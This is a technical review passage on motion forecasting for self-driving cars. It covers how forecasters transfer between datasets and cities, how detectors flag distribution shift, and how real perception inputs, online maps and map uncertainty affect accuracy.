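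## Testing in another city or dataset, and whether the model notices

Unlike re-splitting one dataset, moving a forecaster to another dataset changes the sensors, the map format and the labelling program as well as the traffic. When a company opens service in a new city, usually only some of these change.

The most visible differences are in roads and driving customs. Singapore drives on the left, and traffic on German country roads is much faster than in an American city centre. *Beyond Features* (2025) describes transferring QCNet, a large attention-based forecaster, between Argoverse 2 and a mainly German dataset with speeds of up to 150 km/h. At 150 km/h, a 5% error in a car's estimated speed shifts the end of a six-second forecast by 12.5 metres. Each version of QCNet did best on the dataset it had trained on, and accuracy was generally lower on the German data.

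The datasets also differ in ways that have little to do with traffic. Lane segments are longer in Waymo's maps than in Argoverse 2, so a network would receive the same street divided into different pieces. In Argoverse 2, the model forecasts one agent per scenario, which is never the ego vehicle and stays visible to the end. In Waymo, it forecasts up to eight, which may include the ego vehicle and agents that drop out of view. Waymo's tracks also contain less measurement noise. A model can therefore fail a transfer test because of how a dataset stores its lanes, a problem that a company using its own maps and sensors in a new city might never have.

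### From Argoverse 2 to Waymo and back

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove as many of these differences as they could. They matched the history, the scored horizon and the lane boundaries, and deleted the junction-lane labels, which Waymo lacks. In each Waymo scenario, they used only the first listed target agent that was visible throughout and was not the ego vehicle. They then trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo. In January 2025, Yao and colleagues ran the reverse test, training on 472,235 Waymo scenarios and testing on 24,988 Argoverse 2 scenarios.

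They compared three forecasters: QCNet, with 7.6 million parameters; Forecast-MAE, with 1.9 million; and their own model, EP (for "Everything Polynomial"), with about 0.3 million. EP has two main versions. EP-Q is trained like QCNet, to predict several paths for every agent in the scene, with equal weight on all agents. EP-F is trained like Forecast-MAE, to concentrate on the target agent and predict a single path for each of the others.

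The table gives minFDE in metres at 4.1 seconds, with six predicted paths. The middle column is the error on Waymo plus the published increase.

| Forecaster | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.83 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| EP-F | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| EP-Q | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.92 |

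All four forecasters did much worse on the new dataset. EP-Q's error rose least, by 49%, compared with 74% for QCNet. EP-Q also had the lowest error on Argoverse 2, though by only about a centimetre. Its lead was clearer in minADE, which was 0.61 metres for EP-Q and 0.70 metres for QCNet.

QCNet ran out of memory on Waymo's maps, which have more lanes and points, so the researchers limited it to the 50 agents and 80 map elements nearest the ego vehicle. The full model might have transferred better.

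### Why the smallest model transferred best

EP never receives a track as a list of points. It receives a smooth curve

p(τ) = Σᵢ [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] τⁱ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ cᵢ

where τ runs from 0 to 1 along the curve, n is the degree and the cᵢ are control points that set its shape. For five seconds of history, n is 5, so six control points replace 50 recorded positions. A curve with so few control points cannot follow the jitter from one tenth of a second to the next, so EP has less chance to learn noise that is peculiar to one dataset. The forecasts are polynomials too.

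Map elements are curves of degree 3. Such curves did not fit Waymo's longer lane segments well, so the researchers halved the segments repeatedly until the fitting error was below 0.1 metres. This step probably also makes the two map formats more alike. Some of EP's advantage may therefore come from better data conversion, which would help less if the map formats had already been the same.

Yao and colleagues credit the model's inductive bias, meaning the limits its design places on what it can learn. The results only partly support this. EP-F uses the same polynomials as EP-Q, but its error rose by 0.51 metres, almost as much as Forecast-MAE's 0.54. Polynomials made a large difference only when combined with equal training on all agents. Training EP this way, rather than on target agents alone, reduced the rise in minADE from 0.31 to 0.25 metres. It made no difference for QCNet, possibly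 because of the memory limit.

The restrictions reduce accuracy on familiar data. Under the official Argoverse 2 contest rules, EP-Q's minADE was 0.84 metres, compared with 0.64 for QCNet, though EP-Q was faster, taking 6 milliseconds per scene to QCNet's 121. The doctoral thesis *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) extends the approach to a model that generates whole traffic scenes. It again reports better transfer, but between the same two datasets, so the claim still needs to be tested by another group and on other data.

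### Why the direction mattered

EP-Q transferred much worse after training on Waymo than after training on the other dataset. Waymo has more than twice as many scenarios, and the researchers had expected all models to transfer better after training on it. These are EP-Q's average errors in metres when only one predicted path is scored.

| | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Argoverse 2 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
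| Trained on Waymo | 1.46 | 0.82 |

At least for this model and measure, training on the other dataset instead of the one being tested raised the error by about the same amount in both directions, 0.32 metres on Waymo scenes and 0.30 metres on Argoverse 2 scenes. The results look less even when each trained model is compared across the two datasets. The error of the model trained on Argoverse 2 did not rise when it was tested on Waymo, while the error of the model trained on Waymo rose by 78% on Argoverse 2. Nearly all of this difference arose because the Argoverse 2 scenes were harder.

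Yao and colleagues suspected something similar. Waymo selects scenarios in which something difficult happens soon after the usual 1.1 seconds of history. When the researchers lengthened the history to five seconds, some of those turns and braking manoeuvres moved into the part that the forecaster receives as input. To check, they divided each agent's actual displacement by the distance it would have covered at constant speed:

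d = (forward distance, sideways distance) / (starting speed × 4.1 s)

A car that starts at 10 metres per second and keeps that speed and direction gets (1, 0). One that slows for a left turn and ends 20 metres ahead and 15 metres to the left gets about (0.49, 0.37). The Waymo values were closer to (1, 0) with five seconds of history than with 1.1 seconds, so the task had become easier.

Their other explanation is that tracks in Argoverse 2 are noisier than Waymo's, so a model trained on Waymo may predict poorly on Argoverse 2, while transfer in the other direction is easier. They did not test this by adding known amounts of noise, and they leave the question open.

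Results from Feng and colleagues' UniTraj framework (2024) fit the explanation based on history length. The forecasts covered six seconds and used two seconds of history. The table gives Brier-FDE for MTR.

| | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Trained on Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Trained on Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
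| Trained on all three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Here, Waymo was the better dataset to train on. The model trained on Waymo scored 75% worse on Argoverse 2 than the model trained there, while the model trained on Argoverse 2 scored 120% worse on Waymo than the model trained there. The ranking was the same for Wayformer and AutoBot. So how many seconds count as the past can change which dataset seems to produce the more robust forecaster.

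### Moving between cities in one dataset

To keep the format constant, Feng and colleagues also trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from one nuPlan city at a time. The scores are again Brier-FDE.

| | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Trained in Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Trained in Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

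This is closer to what happens when a company expands, and the losses are still large. The Singapore model had the worst average, which Feng and colleagues attribute to left-hand traffic. That cannot be the whole reason, because the Boston model was 1.7 worse than the local model in Pittsburgh, where traffic also drives on the right, but only 1.3 worse in Singapore. Something else about Pittsburgh's roads or traffic must have differed from the Boston training data. However, the training sets were small, and far more Boston data might have covered more of the situations that occur in Pittsburgh.

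### More data, or data from the right place

Feng and colleagues pooled the three datasets into about two million training samples. Training on the pooled data reduced MTR's error on nuScenes by 21%, which put it first on that leaderboard at the time. The error fell most on rare manoeuvres such as right U-turns, where it dropped from 8.13 to 2.98. Performance did not change on Waymo, which supplied nine tenths of the pool. The small AutoBot model improved less than MTR and became slightly worse on Argoverse 2.

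The pooled training set included recordings from every dataset in the test, so this experiment does not show how the model would perform somewhere new. To test that, the researchers would have had to leave one dataset out of the pool.

*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that MTR and Wayformer, trained on Waymo, made promising forecasts on nuPlan without further training. It takes this as a sign that forecasters learn some general patterns if they have enough data. But enough data may be hard to get. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, notes that Argoverse 2 and Waymo each hold fewer than half a million sequences, compared with 303 million images in one collection used to train image models, and that combining motion datasets remains difficult.

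Variety in the training data may matter more than volume. In Feng and colleagues' earlier comparison with equally large training sets, Waymo still transferred best, so its size was not its only advantage. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, a July 2026 preprint, argues that geographic variety matters more. However, its measure is a "surprise score" on Argoverse 2 scenarios, and a lower score does not necessarily mean a smaller error in metres.

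*STEP* tested models trained on Argoverse 2 on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts, and all of them did much worse than models trained on rounD. After further training on a small part of rounD, they matched and sometimes beat models trained on it from scratch. A model's score on Argoverse 2 was a poor predictor of how much worse it would do on rounD. FJMP and Wayformer were about equally good on Argoverse 2, but FJMP did far worse on the roundabouts.

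### Estimating the loss before a launch

A company would like to know how badly a forecaster will do in a new city before it sends cars there. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues looked for a measure of dataset similarity that predicts this in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026). They trained one network on 24 datasets to summarise each scene as 32 numbers, and described each dataset by the average and spread of those summaries.

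To compare two datasets they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. With a single number per scene, it is

D = ln(σₜ/σₑ) + [σₑ² + (μₑ − μₜ)²] / (2σₜ²) − ½

where μₜ and σₜ are the average and spread of the training dataset, and μₑ and σₑ those of the test dataset. Suppose the averages are equal, the training data have a spread of 3 and the test data a spread of 1. Then D is 0.65. If the two datasets swap roles, D is 2.90. Training on varied traffic and testing on uniform traffic should therefore work better than the reverse.

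This holds for the real datasets. D was 358 with Waymo as the training set and nuScenes as the test set, and 36,602 with the two swapped. In UniTraj, MTR trained on Waymo was only 8% worse on nuScenes than the local model, whereas MTR trained on nuScenes had three and a half times the local model's error on Waymo.

Westny and colleagues trained a reduced QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. The rank correlation between D and the error after transfer was 0.81, where 1 would mean that D and the error ranked the pairs in the same order. The ratio of average speeds alone gave a correlation of 0.62.

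These figures probably overstate how well D would choose between similar cities. The 24 datasets range from pedestrians outside a hotel to cars on German motorways, and poor transfer between such different settings is easy to predict. The study also ranks pairs by the model's error, not by how much that error exceeds a local model's, so a test set that is hard for every model counts as a poor transfer. The method needs recordings from the new city, though not a finished forecaster.

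Adapting a forecaster to a new city can also make it less accurate in the old one. For 20 pairs of datasets, Westny and colleagues trained a model on the first dataset, trained it further on the second, and then tested it on the first again. The more the two datasets differed, the more accuracy the model had generally lost on the first. A company that runs one forecaster in several cities would have to repeat its old tests each time it adapts the forecaster to another city.

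### The Shifts dataset and the retention curve

Training can't cover every situation, so it would help if a forecaster could signal when its predictions may be unreliable. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) provides a dataset for testing this, collected by the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. It has 600,000 ten-second scenes from six places, labelled by season, time of day and weather. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. One part of the final test set matches those conditions, while the other comes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, and also includes rain and snow.

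The baseline was an ensemble of five recurrent networks, each trained separately to imitate recorded driving. Its minADE rose from 0.78 metres in the matching scenes to 1.01 metres in the shifted ones, and its minFDE rose from 1.64 to 2.28 metres. Place and weather changed together, so these averages don't separate their effects. There was also no model trained on local data from Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor to show how hard those scenes were to predict.

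Malinin and colleagues use a retention curve to measure both a model's accuracy and how well its uncertainty matches its errors. The curve starts at the average error over all scenes. They then replace the forecast for the most uncertain scene with the correct answer, as if a perfect human had taken over, and recalculate the average. They repeat this for the next most uncertain scene until they have replaced every forecast. The area under the curve is smaller if the errors are smaller, or if the model is most uncertain where its errors are largest.

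Suppose two forecasters make the same errors in four scenes: 5 metres in A, 2 metres in B, 0.6 metres in C and 0.4 metres in D. Forecaster X is most uncertain about A, then B, C and D. Forecaster Y is most uncertain about B, then C and D, and is confident about A.

| Scenes handed over | Average error, X | Average error, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 1 | 0.75 m | 1.50 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 1.35 m |
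| 3 | 0.10 m | 1.25 m |
| 4 | 0 m | 0 m |

If straight lines connect the points, the area is 0.525 for X and 1.275 for Y. Handing over scenes at random would give a straight line on average and an area of 1.0, half the initial error. Y does worse than random because it hands over the scene with its largest error last. An ordinary error score would be the same for both forecasters.

Over the whole test set, the Yandex ensemble had an average error of 1.08 metres, weighted by the confidence in each path. Random handover would give an area of half that, 0.54, but the actual area was 0.26. The ensemble's uncertainty was therefore a fairly good guide to which forecasts were wrong.

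The ensemble's uncertainty score was barely better than guessing at telling whether a scene came from the shifted part of the data. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The ensemble reached 52%, and guessing gives 50%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that a lot of uncertainty comes from the traffic itself. At a T-junction in Moscow, a car without its indicator on may turn either way, so a forecaster should be uncertain even though the place is familiar. It can reasonably be confident on an empty, straight road in Ann Arbor, even though that city is unfamiliar.

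The retention curve assumes a perfect human who corrects every forecast handed over, but nobody can supply the correct path of a nearby cyclist within a tenth of a second. In practice, handing over means slowing down or asking a remote operator for help. The curve therefore measures how well a forecaster ranks its predictions by likely error, not how much the vehicle would gain from handing over.

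### Forecasting the past to detect a shift

Later detectors do better on the Shifts data. One that fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to a forecaster's internal vectors reached an AUROC of 56.8%. The detector in *Forecasting the Past* (CVPR 2026) reached 71.0%.

The detector checks a forecast of motion that has already happened, because the true future is not yet known when the model makes its prediction. It splits the recorded history in two, forecasts the second half from the first, and compares the result with what the agent did. An extra decoder makes this forecast from the existing encoder's vectors. Only the new decoder is trained, so the original forecasts do not change.

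The size of the error on the second half turned out to be a poor signal, with an AUROC of 51%. The detector uses its gradient instead:

score = ‖∇ₕ L‖

Here L is the loss on the second half, h is the set of numbers entering the decoder's last layer, and the gradient measures how strongly a small change in h would affect L. In unfamiliar scenes, h tends to need a larger correction. The whole calculation took 3 to 4 milliseconds in a driving simulator.

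The score was less reliable on the first Argoverse dataset, where *Forecasting the Past* used the held-out turns and fast tracks as the unfamiliar cases. The AUROC was 70% to 79%, but results varied considerably between runs, and unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than familiar ones. The researchers attribute this to unstable training after they removed so many tracks. Such a reversal would be a serious problem in deployed vehicles, because a company has to decide in advance whether a high or a low score should trigger a warning.

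In the simulator, the detector also distinguished episodes one second before a crash from safe ones, with an AUROC of about 96% at junctions and roundabouts. One second is too short for a car travelling at 10 metres per second to stop, even under hard braking.

Both real-data tests label a scene as shifted based on where it comes from or what manoeuvre it contains, regardless of whether the forecast was wrong. So an alarm on the empty road in Ann Arbor counts as a success, while an alarm for a badly predicted car in Moscow counts as a mistake. A retention curve for the new detector would show whether it also flags unreliable forecasts.

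### Switching to a simpler forecaster

A warning that a forecast is unreliable is useful only if the vehicle has a better alternative. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) had the vehicle switch to a constant-velocity forecast, which doesn't depend on training data. They tried two ways of deciding when to switch. One trains three copies of MTR from different random starts and switches when their forecasts disagree by more than a set amount. The other uses a selector trained on forecasts that MTR makes during its own training, including the bad early ones. The selector receives each of these with a constant-velocity forecast and learns which of the two is closer to the recording.

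The table gives minADE in metres for transfers between Waymo and the first Argoverse dataset.

| | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR alone | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity alone | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switch when three MTR copies disagree | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Learned selector | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

After the move to Argoverse, a straight-line forecast was more accurate than MTR, one of the best forecasters of its time, and the disagreement rule improved the results. In the other direction, the rule replaced too many MTR forecasts that were better than a straight line, so the results were worse than using MTR alone. The learned selector was more accurate than either forecaster in both directions. However, it could only be as accurate as the better of the two forecasts in each scene, and its errors were still six to seven times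 those of a local model.

MTR's errors here are so large that something besides the traffic may have contributed to them. In UniTraj, the Waymo-trained MTR had a Brier-FDE of 3.63 on Argoverse 2, whereas Li and colleagues report a minFDE of 12.88 metres on the first Argoverse dataset. The test data differ, but UniTraj also put more work into matching the data formats. If an input mismatch caused part of the failure, a fallback would be less valuable to a company that uses the same format when it moves to a new city.

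### The cost of false alarms and missed shifts

*Forecasting the Past* gives no false-alarm rates, but an AUROC of 71% allows a rough estimate. If the scores of familiar and shifted scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that raises an alarm in 5% of familiar scenes would catch 19% of shifted ones. To catch 90%, it would have to raise an alarm in 69% of familiar scenes.

If 1% of scenes are shifted, the detector with the 5% threshold raises 495 false alarms and 19 correct ones in 10,000 ten-second scenes, or about 28 hours of driving. That is a false alarm about every three and a half minutes. If the car slows each time, passengers and following drivers will soon notice, and sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. A remote operator who is called for every alarm will learn to expect that nothing is wrong.

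False alarms also reduce accuracy if they trigger a switch to a simpler forecaster. In Li and colleagues' results, replacing MTR with a constant-velocity forecast would raise the error from 0.75 to 6.57 metres on familiar Waymo traffic, but lower it from 6.85 to 3.27 metres on unfamiliar Argoverse traffic. With the detection rates above, switching at every alarm would reduce the average error only if at least 30% of scenes were unfamiliar.

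If a shift goes undetected, the vehicle keeps driving at its normal speed on a forecast that may be wrong despite a high confidence score. In the same calculation, 81 of the 100 shifted scenes would raise no alarm. Many of these misses would be harmless, because the road is empty or the forecast happens to be right. The average error in metres is a poor measure of the danger in the rest, since one missed pedestrian can matter more than hundreds of needless slowdowns.

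A weak detector is much more useful for noticing a lasting change. If the car averages the score over 25 scenes, about four minutes of driving, the same assumptions give a detection rate of about 99% with 5% false alarms. Neighbouring scenes share streets and weather, so the real detection rate would be lower or detection would take longer. Such a detector could still plausibly recognise that the car has entered an unfamiliar city or a snowstorm. In a familiar city, it could not reliably catch a single strange junction, where the car has only a few seconds to react.

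## Forecasting from the car's own maps and tracks

A forecaster can lose accuracy even in a familiar city if its map and tracks are worse than the curated ones benchmarks supply. A vehicle in service uses either a prepared map, which may be out of date, or one it estimates from its sensors as it drives, which is called online mapping. Its tracks have gaps and position errors, and the tracker sometimes assigns one car's identity to another.

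*Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023) tested two forecasters trained on curated data, AgentFormer and LaPred, on nuScenes after replacing either the tracks or the map with the output of real perception programs. AgentFormer receives the map as an overhead picture, while LaPred receives lines and relies on the lanes closest to the target agent. The study used seven trackers, three with lidar and four with cameras. Among its online mappers, SimpleBEV and LaRa draw an overhead picture, and MapTR outputs lines. The study also covered ViP3D and UniAD, two end-to-end systems that learn perception and forecasting together.

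### Matching forecasts to real vehicles

A live tracker numbers vehicles arbitrarily, so its output does not show which labelled vehicle a forecast belongs to. Xu and colleagues paired tracked vehicles with labelled ones by their positions at the moment of the forecast, using Hungarian matching, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. They rejected pairs more than 2 metres apart.

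After matching, minADE, minFDE and miss rate cover only the vehicles that the tracker found. A system that finds two of ten cars pays no penalty for the other eight, and the two are probably close and easy to follow. Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, showed that simple baselines could exploit the standard scores in this way, and proposed a joint score for detection and forecasting, mAPf. In Xu and colleagues' version, a forecast is correct if the detected position is within 2 metres of the true one and the best path ends within 4 metres of the true end point. The score combines

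precision = correct forecasts / all forecasts

recall = correct forecasts / all labelled vehicles

by averaging precision over rising levels of recall, so both missed vehicles and phantom ones lower it. A perfect system scores 1.

### Missed vehicles explain much of the tracking loss

The table shows the results obtained with a curated map. The share of missed positions is calculated from the published error counts and the overall tracking score, which equals 1 − (false detections + misses + identity switches) / true positions.

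| Source of tracks | Positions missed | AgentFormer mAPf | LaPred mAPf | LaPred minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0% | 0.343 | 0.757 | 1.21 m |
| True positions, identities from a tracker | 0% | 0.317 | 0.730 | 1.35 m |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 49% | 0.112 | 0.285 | 1.60 m |
| VoxelNext (lidar) | 51% | 0.096 | 0.317 | 1.67 m |
| MegVii with AB3DMOT (lidar) | 60% | 0.089 | 0.227 | 2.14 m |
| MUTR3D, larger network (camera) | 65% | 0.055 | 0.198 | 1.89 m |
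| MUTR3D, smaller network (camera) | 65% | 0.042 | 0.152 | 2.24 m |
| ViP3D (camera) | 67% | 0.056 | 0.142 | 2.04 m |
| UniAD (camera) | 69% | 0.069 | 0.180 | 2.14 m |

Even with the best tracker for each forecaster, mAPf fell by 58% for LaPred and 67% for AgentFormer. Identity errors caused little of this drop. When the positions were correct and only the identities came from a tracker, mAPf fell by 4% and 8%, respectively, although identities are also easier to track when every position is correct.

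VoxelNext missed about half of the true positions. If LaPred had forecast the remaining vehicles as well as before, its mAPf would have been roughly 0.757 × 0.49 = 0.37, not far above the actual 0.317. LaPred's average error on the vehicles that VoxelNext did find rose by 38%, a substantial change but much smaller than the fall in mAPf. In one case, the miss rate did not reflect the missed positions at all. AgentFormer's miss rate was 35.3% with ViP3D's tracks and 35.9% with the labels, even though ViP3D missed two thirds of the positions.

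Xu and colleagues also added artificial errors to clean tracks. Shifting past positions by up to 2 metres harmed forecasts the most, and swapping identities between neighbours harmed them much less. They never deleted a vehicle at the moment of the forecast, because it would then be impossible to forecast its motion. Their ranking therefore covers only vehicles that the car has detected, and leaves out the most serious failure, which is not detecting a vehicle at all.

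Further training on UniAD's imperfect tracks cut LaPred's minADE on such tracks by 25%, from 2.14 to 1.61 metres, but raised its mAPf only from 0.180 to 0.198. A forecaster cannot recover a vehicle that the tracker never reported. The training examples also contained unrealistically few errors, because perception programs do better on recordings they have trained on. MapTR, for instance, had a mapping accuracy of 94.7 on the training recordings and 62.8 on the validation recordings. Running each perception program on recordings it had not trained on would give the forecaster more realistic errors to learn from.

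### How much the map costs

Xu and colleagues then restored the labelled tracks and changed the map.

| Map, mAPf | AgentFormer | LaPred |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | 0.388 | 0.760 |
| Empty, no further training | 0.057 | 0.239 |
| Estimated, no further training | 0.034 | 0.302 |
| Empty, after further training | 0.289 | 0.460 |
| Estimated, after further training | 0.361 | 0.499 |

The estimated maps come from SimpleBEV for AgentFormer and MapTR for LaPred. LaRa's maps gave slightly lower scores than SimpleBEV's.

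Without further training, switching to estimated maps reduced LaPred's performance about as much as using the best tracker did. Training on estimated maps cut the performance loss from 60% to 34% for LaPred and from 91% to 7% for AgentFormer. Training LaPred on VoxelNext's tracks left a loss of 55%. Tracking therefore remained the larger problem after training, and much of the initial loss from estimated maps occurred because the forecasters had never trained on them.

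Xu and colleagues conclude that online maps cannot yet replace curated ones. Their results clearly support this for LaPred, where replacing an empty map with MapTR's gave only 13% of the benefit of a curated map. The conclusion is too pessimistic for AgentFormer, where SimpleBEV's map gave 73% of that benefit.

The end-to-end systems barely used their maps. Replacing UniAD's map with an empty one lowered its mAPf from 0.117 to 0.112, and further training without a map brought it back to 0.118. LaPred reached a higher mAPf, 0.143, when given UniAD's tracks. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that end-to-end systems were not yet better. However, LaPred seems to have kept its curated map in this comparison, and UniAD did better on minADE, at 1.84 metres against 2.50. These are 2023 systems, so the result is poor evidence about current ones.

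### What real input errors add to removal tests

Tests that remove parts of a forecaster's input measure the effect of missing information, but a car's own perception also supplies wrong information. AgentFormer did worse with an unfamiliar estimated map than with an empty one, so a forecaster that copes without a map may still fail with a bad one. Testing with real perception errors also shows whether further training can recover the lost accuracy, which matters to a company choosing between better sensors and a better forecaster.

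They are harder to interpret, though, because several things change together. MapTR outputs road edges, lane dividers and crosswalks, but LaPred uses lanes, so even a flawless MapTR map would lack something LaPred needs. When Xu and colleagues deleted lanes and drivable areas from the curated map, mAPf fell by 20% for LaPred and 24% for AgentFormer. Deleting the dividers lowered it by 12% and 13%. Online maps also cover a much smaller area than curated ones. Cutting a curated map down to the same elements and area would show how much of the loss is due to mapping errors.

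The map elements also overlap in content. An earlier version of the study, *Challenges of Using Real-World Sensory Inputs for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023), reports that removing either road dividers or lane dividers alone lowered AgentFormer's mAPf by just 0.001. One kind of divider may partly make up for the loss of the other, so removing one element at a time can understate their joint value.

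All the trackers did worse on vehicles far from the car, but forecasts from labelled tracks also got worse with distance. Xu and colleagues attribute this to less accurate labels. If they are right, some of the measured forecast error is actually label error. They recommend reporting scores by distance from the car. Two years later, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* still listed a rigorous benchmark under realistic conditions among the field's needs.

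### Giving the forecaster the map's uncertainty

An online map normally gives the same apparent precision to a lane edge in full view and one hidden behind a parked van. Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, changed the mapper so that it also estimates how far off each point may be. For each coordinate v of a map point, the mapper outputs a best estimate μ and a spread b, which define a Laplace distribution:

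p(v) = (1 / 2b) exp(−|v − μ| / b)

Training minimises

loss = ln(2b) + |v − μ| / b

If the estimate is 1 metre off, the loss is 8.4 with a spread of 0.1 metres and 1.7 with a spread of 1 metre. If it is 0.05 metres off, the loss is −1.1 with the smaller spread and 0.7 with the larger one. The mapper therefore has the lowest loss when its spread matches its typical error. The forecaster receives the estimate μ, the spread b and the probability that the point belongs to each type of map element.

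The learned spread was larger for hidden and distant parts of the road, and for crosswalks at night. Adding it barely changed mapping accuracy for three of the four mappers, but StreamMapNet's accuracy fell by 10%.

Gu and colleagues trained two forecasters, HiVT and DenseTNT, on each mapper's output with and without the uncertainty. The forecasts covered three seconds, half the horizon in Xu and colleagues' study. Adding the uncertainty improved HiVT with every mapper, lowering its minFDE by 3% to 6%, or 2 to 5 centimetres, and its miss rate by 7% to 15%. DenseTNT's results were mixed. Its minADE rose from 1.21 to 1.26 metres with MapTRv2 but fell from 0.95 to 0.90 metres with StreamMapNet.

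The type of map mattered more than the uncertainty. MapTRv2 maps the road considerably more accurately than MapTR, yet forecasts based on its maps were no better, so a mapping score is an unreliable guide to how useful a map will be for forecasting. A version of MapTRv2 that also estimates lane centrelines gave the best forecasts. Using its maps without uncertainty, DenseTNT had a miss rate of 15.2%, compared with 19.0% using the true centrelines. The mapper sometimes drew several centrelines in one lane, which gave DenseTNT more end points to choose from.

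Two later papers tested the same forecasters and mappers. The table shows miss rates with MapTRv2's centreline maps. A forecast counts as a miss if its end point is more than 2 metres off.

| Method | HiVT, plain → with uncertainty | DenseTNT, plain → with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2024 | 8.5% → 7.3% | 15.2% → 15.9% |
| Same method, re-run in 2025 | 8.7% → 7.4% | 17.2% → 20.8% |
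| Direction of error and gating, 2025 | 8.7% → 7.2% | 17.2% → 15.9% |
| Two estimates compared, 2026 | 8.5% → 5.7% | 15.2% → 15.1% |

The 2025 rows come from *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*. In its re-run, the original method again improved HiVT but made DenseTNT worse with most mappers. Adding map uncertainty made no practical difference to HiVT in the 52% of scenarios where the ego vehicle turned by almost the same amount in the next two seconds as in the last two (minADE was 0.349 metres with uncertainty and 0.347 without). It helped when the vehicle began or ended a turn, presumably because past motion is then a poor guide and the forecast depends more on the map.

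The 2025 method therefore makes one forecast with the map's uncertainty and one without, and a small network weights them according to the predicted motion. The forecast without uncertainty got an average weight of 0.82 in steady driving and 0.37 otherwise. The method also describes the direction of a likely error, since the position of a point on a lane edge can be uncertain along the edge but not across it. The paper's headline result is a 23.6% reduction in DenseTNT's miss rate, from 20.8% with the older method to 15.9%. Compared with the plain map, the reduction is 7.5%.

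*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction*, a preprint by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is the latest of the three. Their mapper estimates each map element twice, from deeper and shallower layers of its image network, and uses the difference between the estimates to measure uncertainty about the element's position and type. Type uncertainty accounted for most of the gain. With MapTR's maps, type uncertainty alone reduced HiVT's minADE from 0.402 to 0.364 metres, and adding positional uncertainty gave 0.366. Positional uncertainty alone raised DenseTNT's miss rate from 35% to 43%.

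Some of the paper's percentages overstate the results. For HiVT with StreamMapNet, it reports a 22% lower miss rate than Gu and colleagues' method, but its own figures show a drop from 8.61% to 7.96%, a reduction of 8%. The baseline results are identical to those Gu and colleagues published, while the new models used different training settings, which may explain part of the improvement.

Other researchers pass the uncertainty on to the planner. *UncAD* (2025) uses it in an end-to-end system to predict other agents' paths and plan the ego vehicle's. The system chooses the ego vehicle's path based on collision risk and how uncertain the drivable area is.

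### Online maps in snow and after sensor failures

All these forecasting experiments used ordinary nuScenes recordings with working sensors. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, tested how online mapping itself holds up in worse conditions. Their benchmark, MapBench, applies 29 simulated corruptions to the nuScenes validation data: eight for cameras, eight for lidar and 13 for systems that combine the two. They include fog, snow, low light, motion blur, lost frames and dead cameras. Hao and colleagues tested 31 mapping models and variants, and measured the share of accuracy that each one kept:

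resilience = average accuracy over three levels of severity / accuracy on clean data

The eight main camera models kept only 41% to 57% of their accuracy, averaged over the camera corruptions. Snow did the most harm, followed by lost frames and failed cameras. Snow also reduced the lidar models' accuracy by more than 80%, as did a change to a sensor with fewer laser beams. A company that replaces its lidar may therefore need to retrain its mapper even if the roads and weather stay the same.

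Combining sensors did not guarantee a reliable backup. When the camera images disappeared, accuracy fell by 40.0% for the combined version of MapTR and by 68.9% for HIMap, a newer model. HIMap was more accurate on clean data, at 74.3 against MapTR's 62.5. But over the combined corruptions it kept an average of only 42% of that accuracy, compared with 57% for MapTR, so MapTR's maps were more accurate on average under those corruptions.

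StreamMapNet's resilience rose from 47% to 56% when it could use its memory of earlier frames, probably because a lane edge that is hidden now may have been visible a second ago. Varying the colours and brightness of the training images also helped, but flipping or rotating them slightly reduced resilience.

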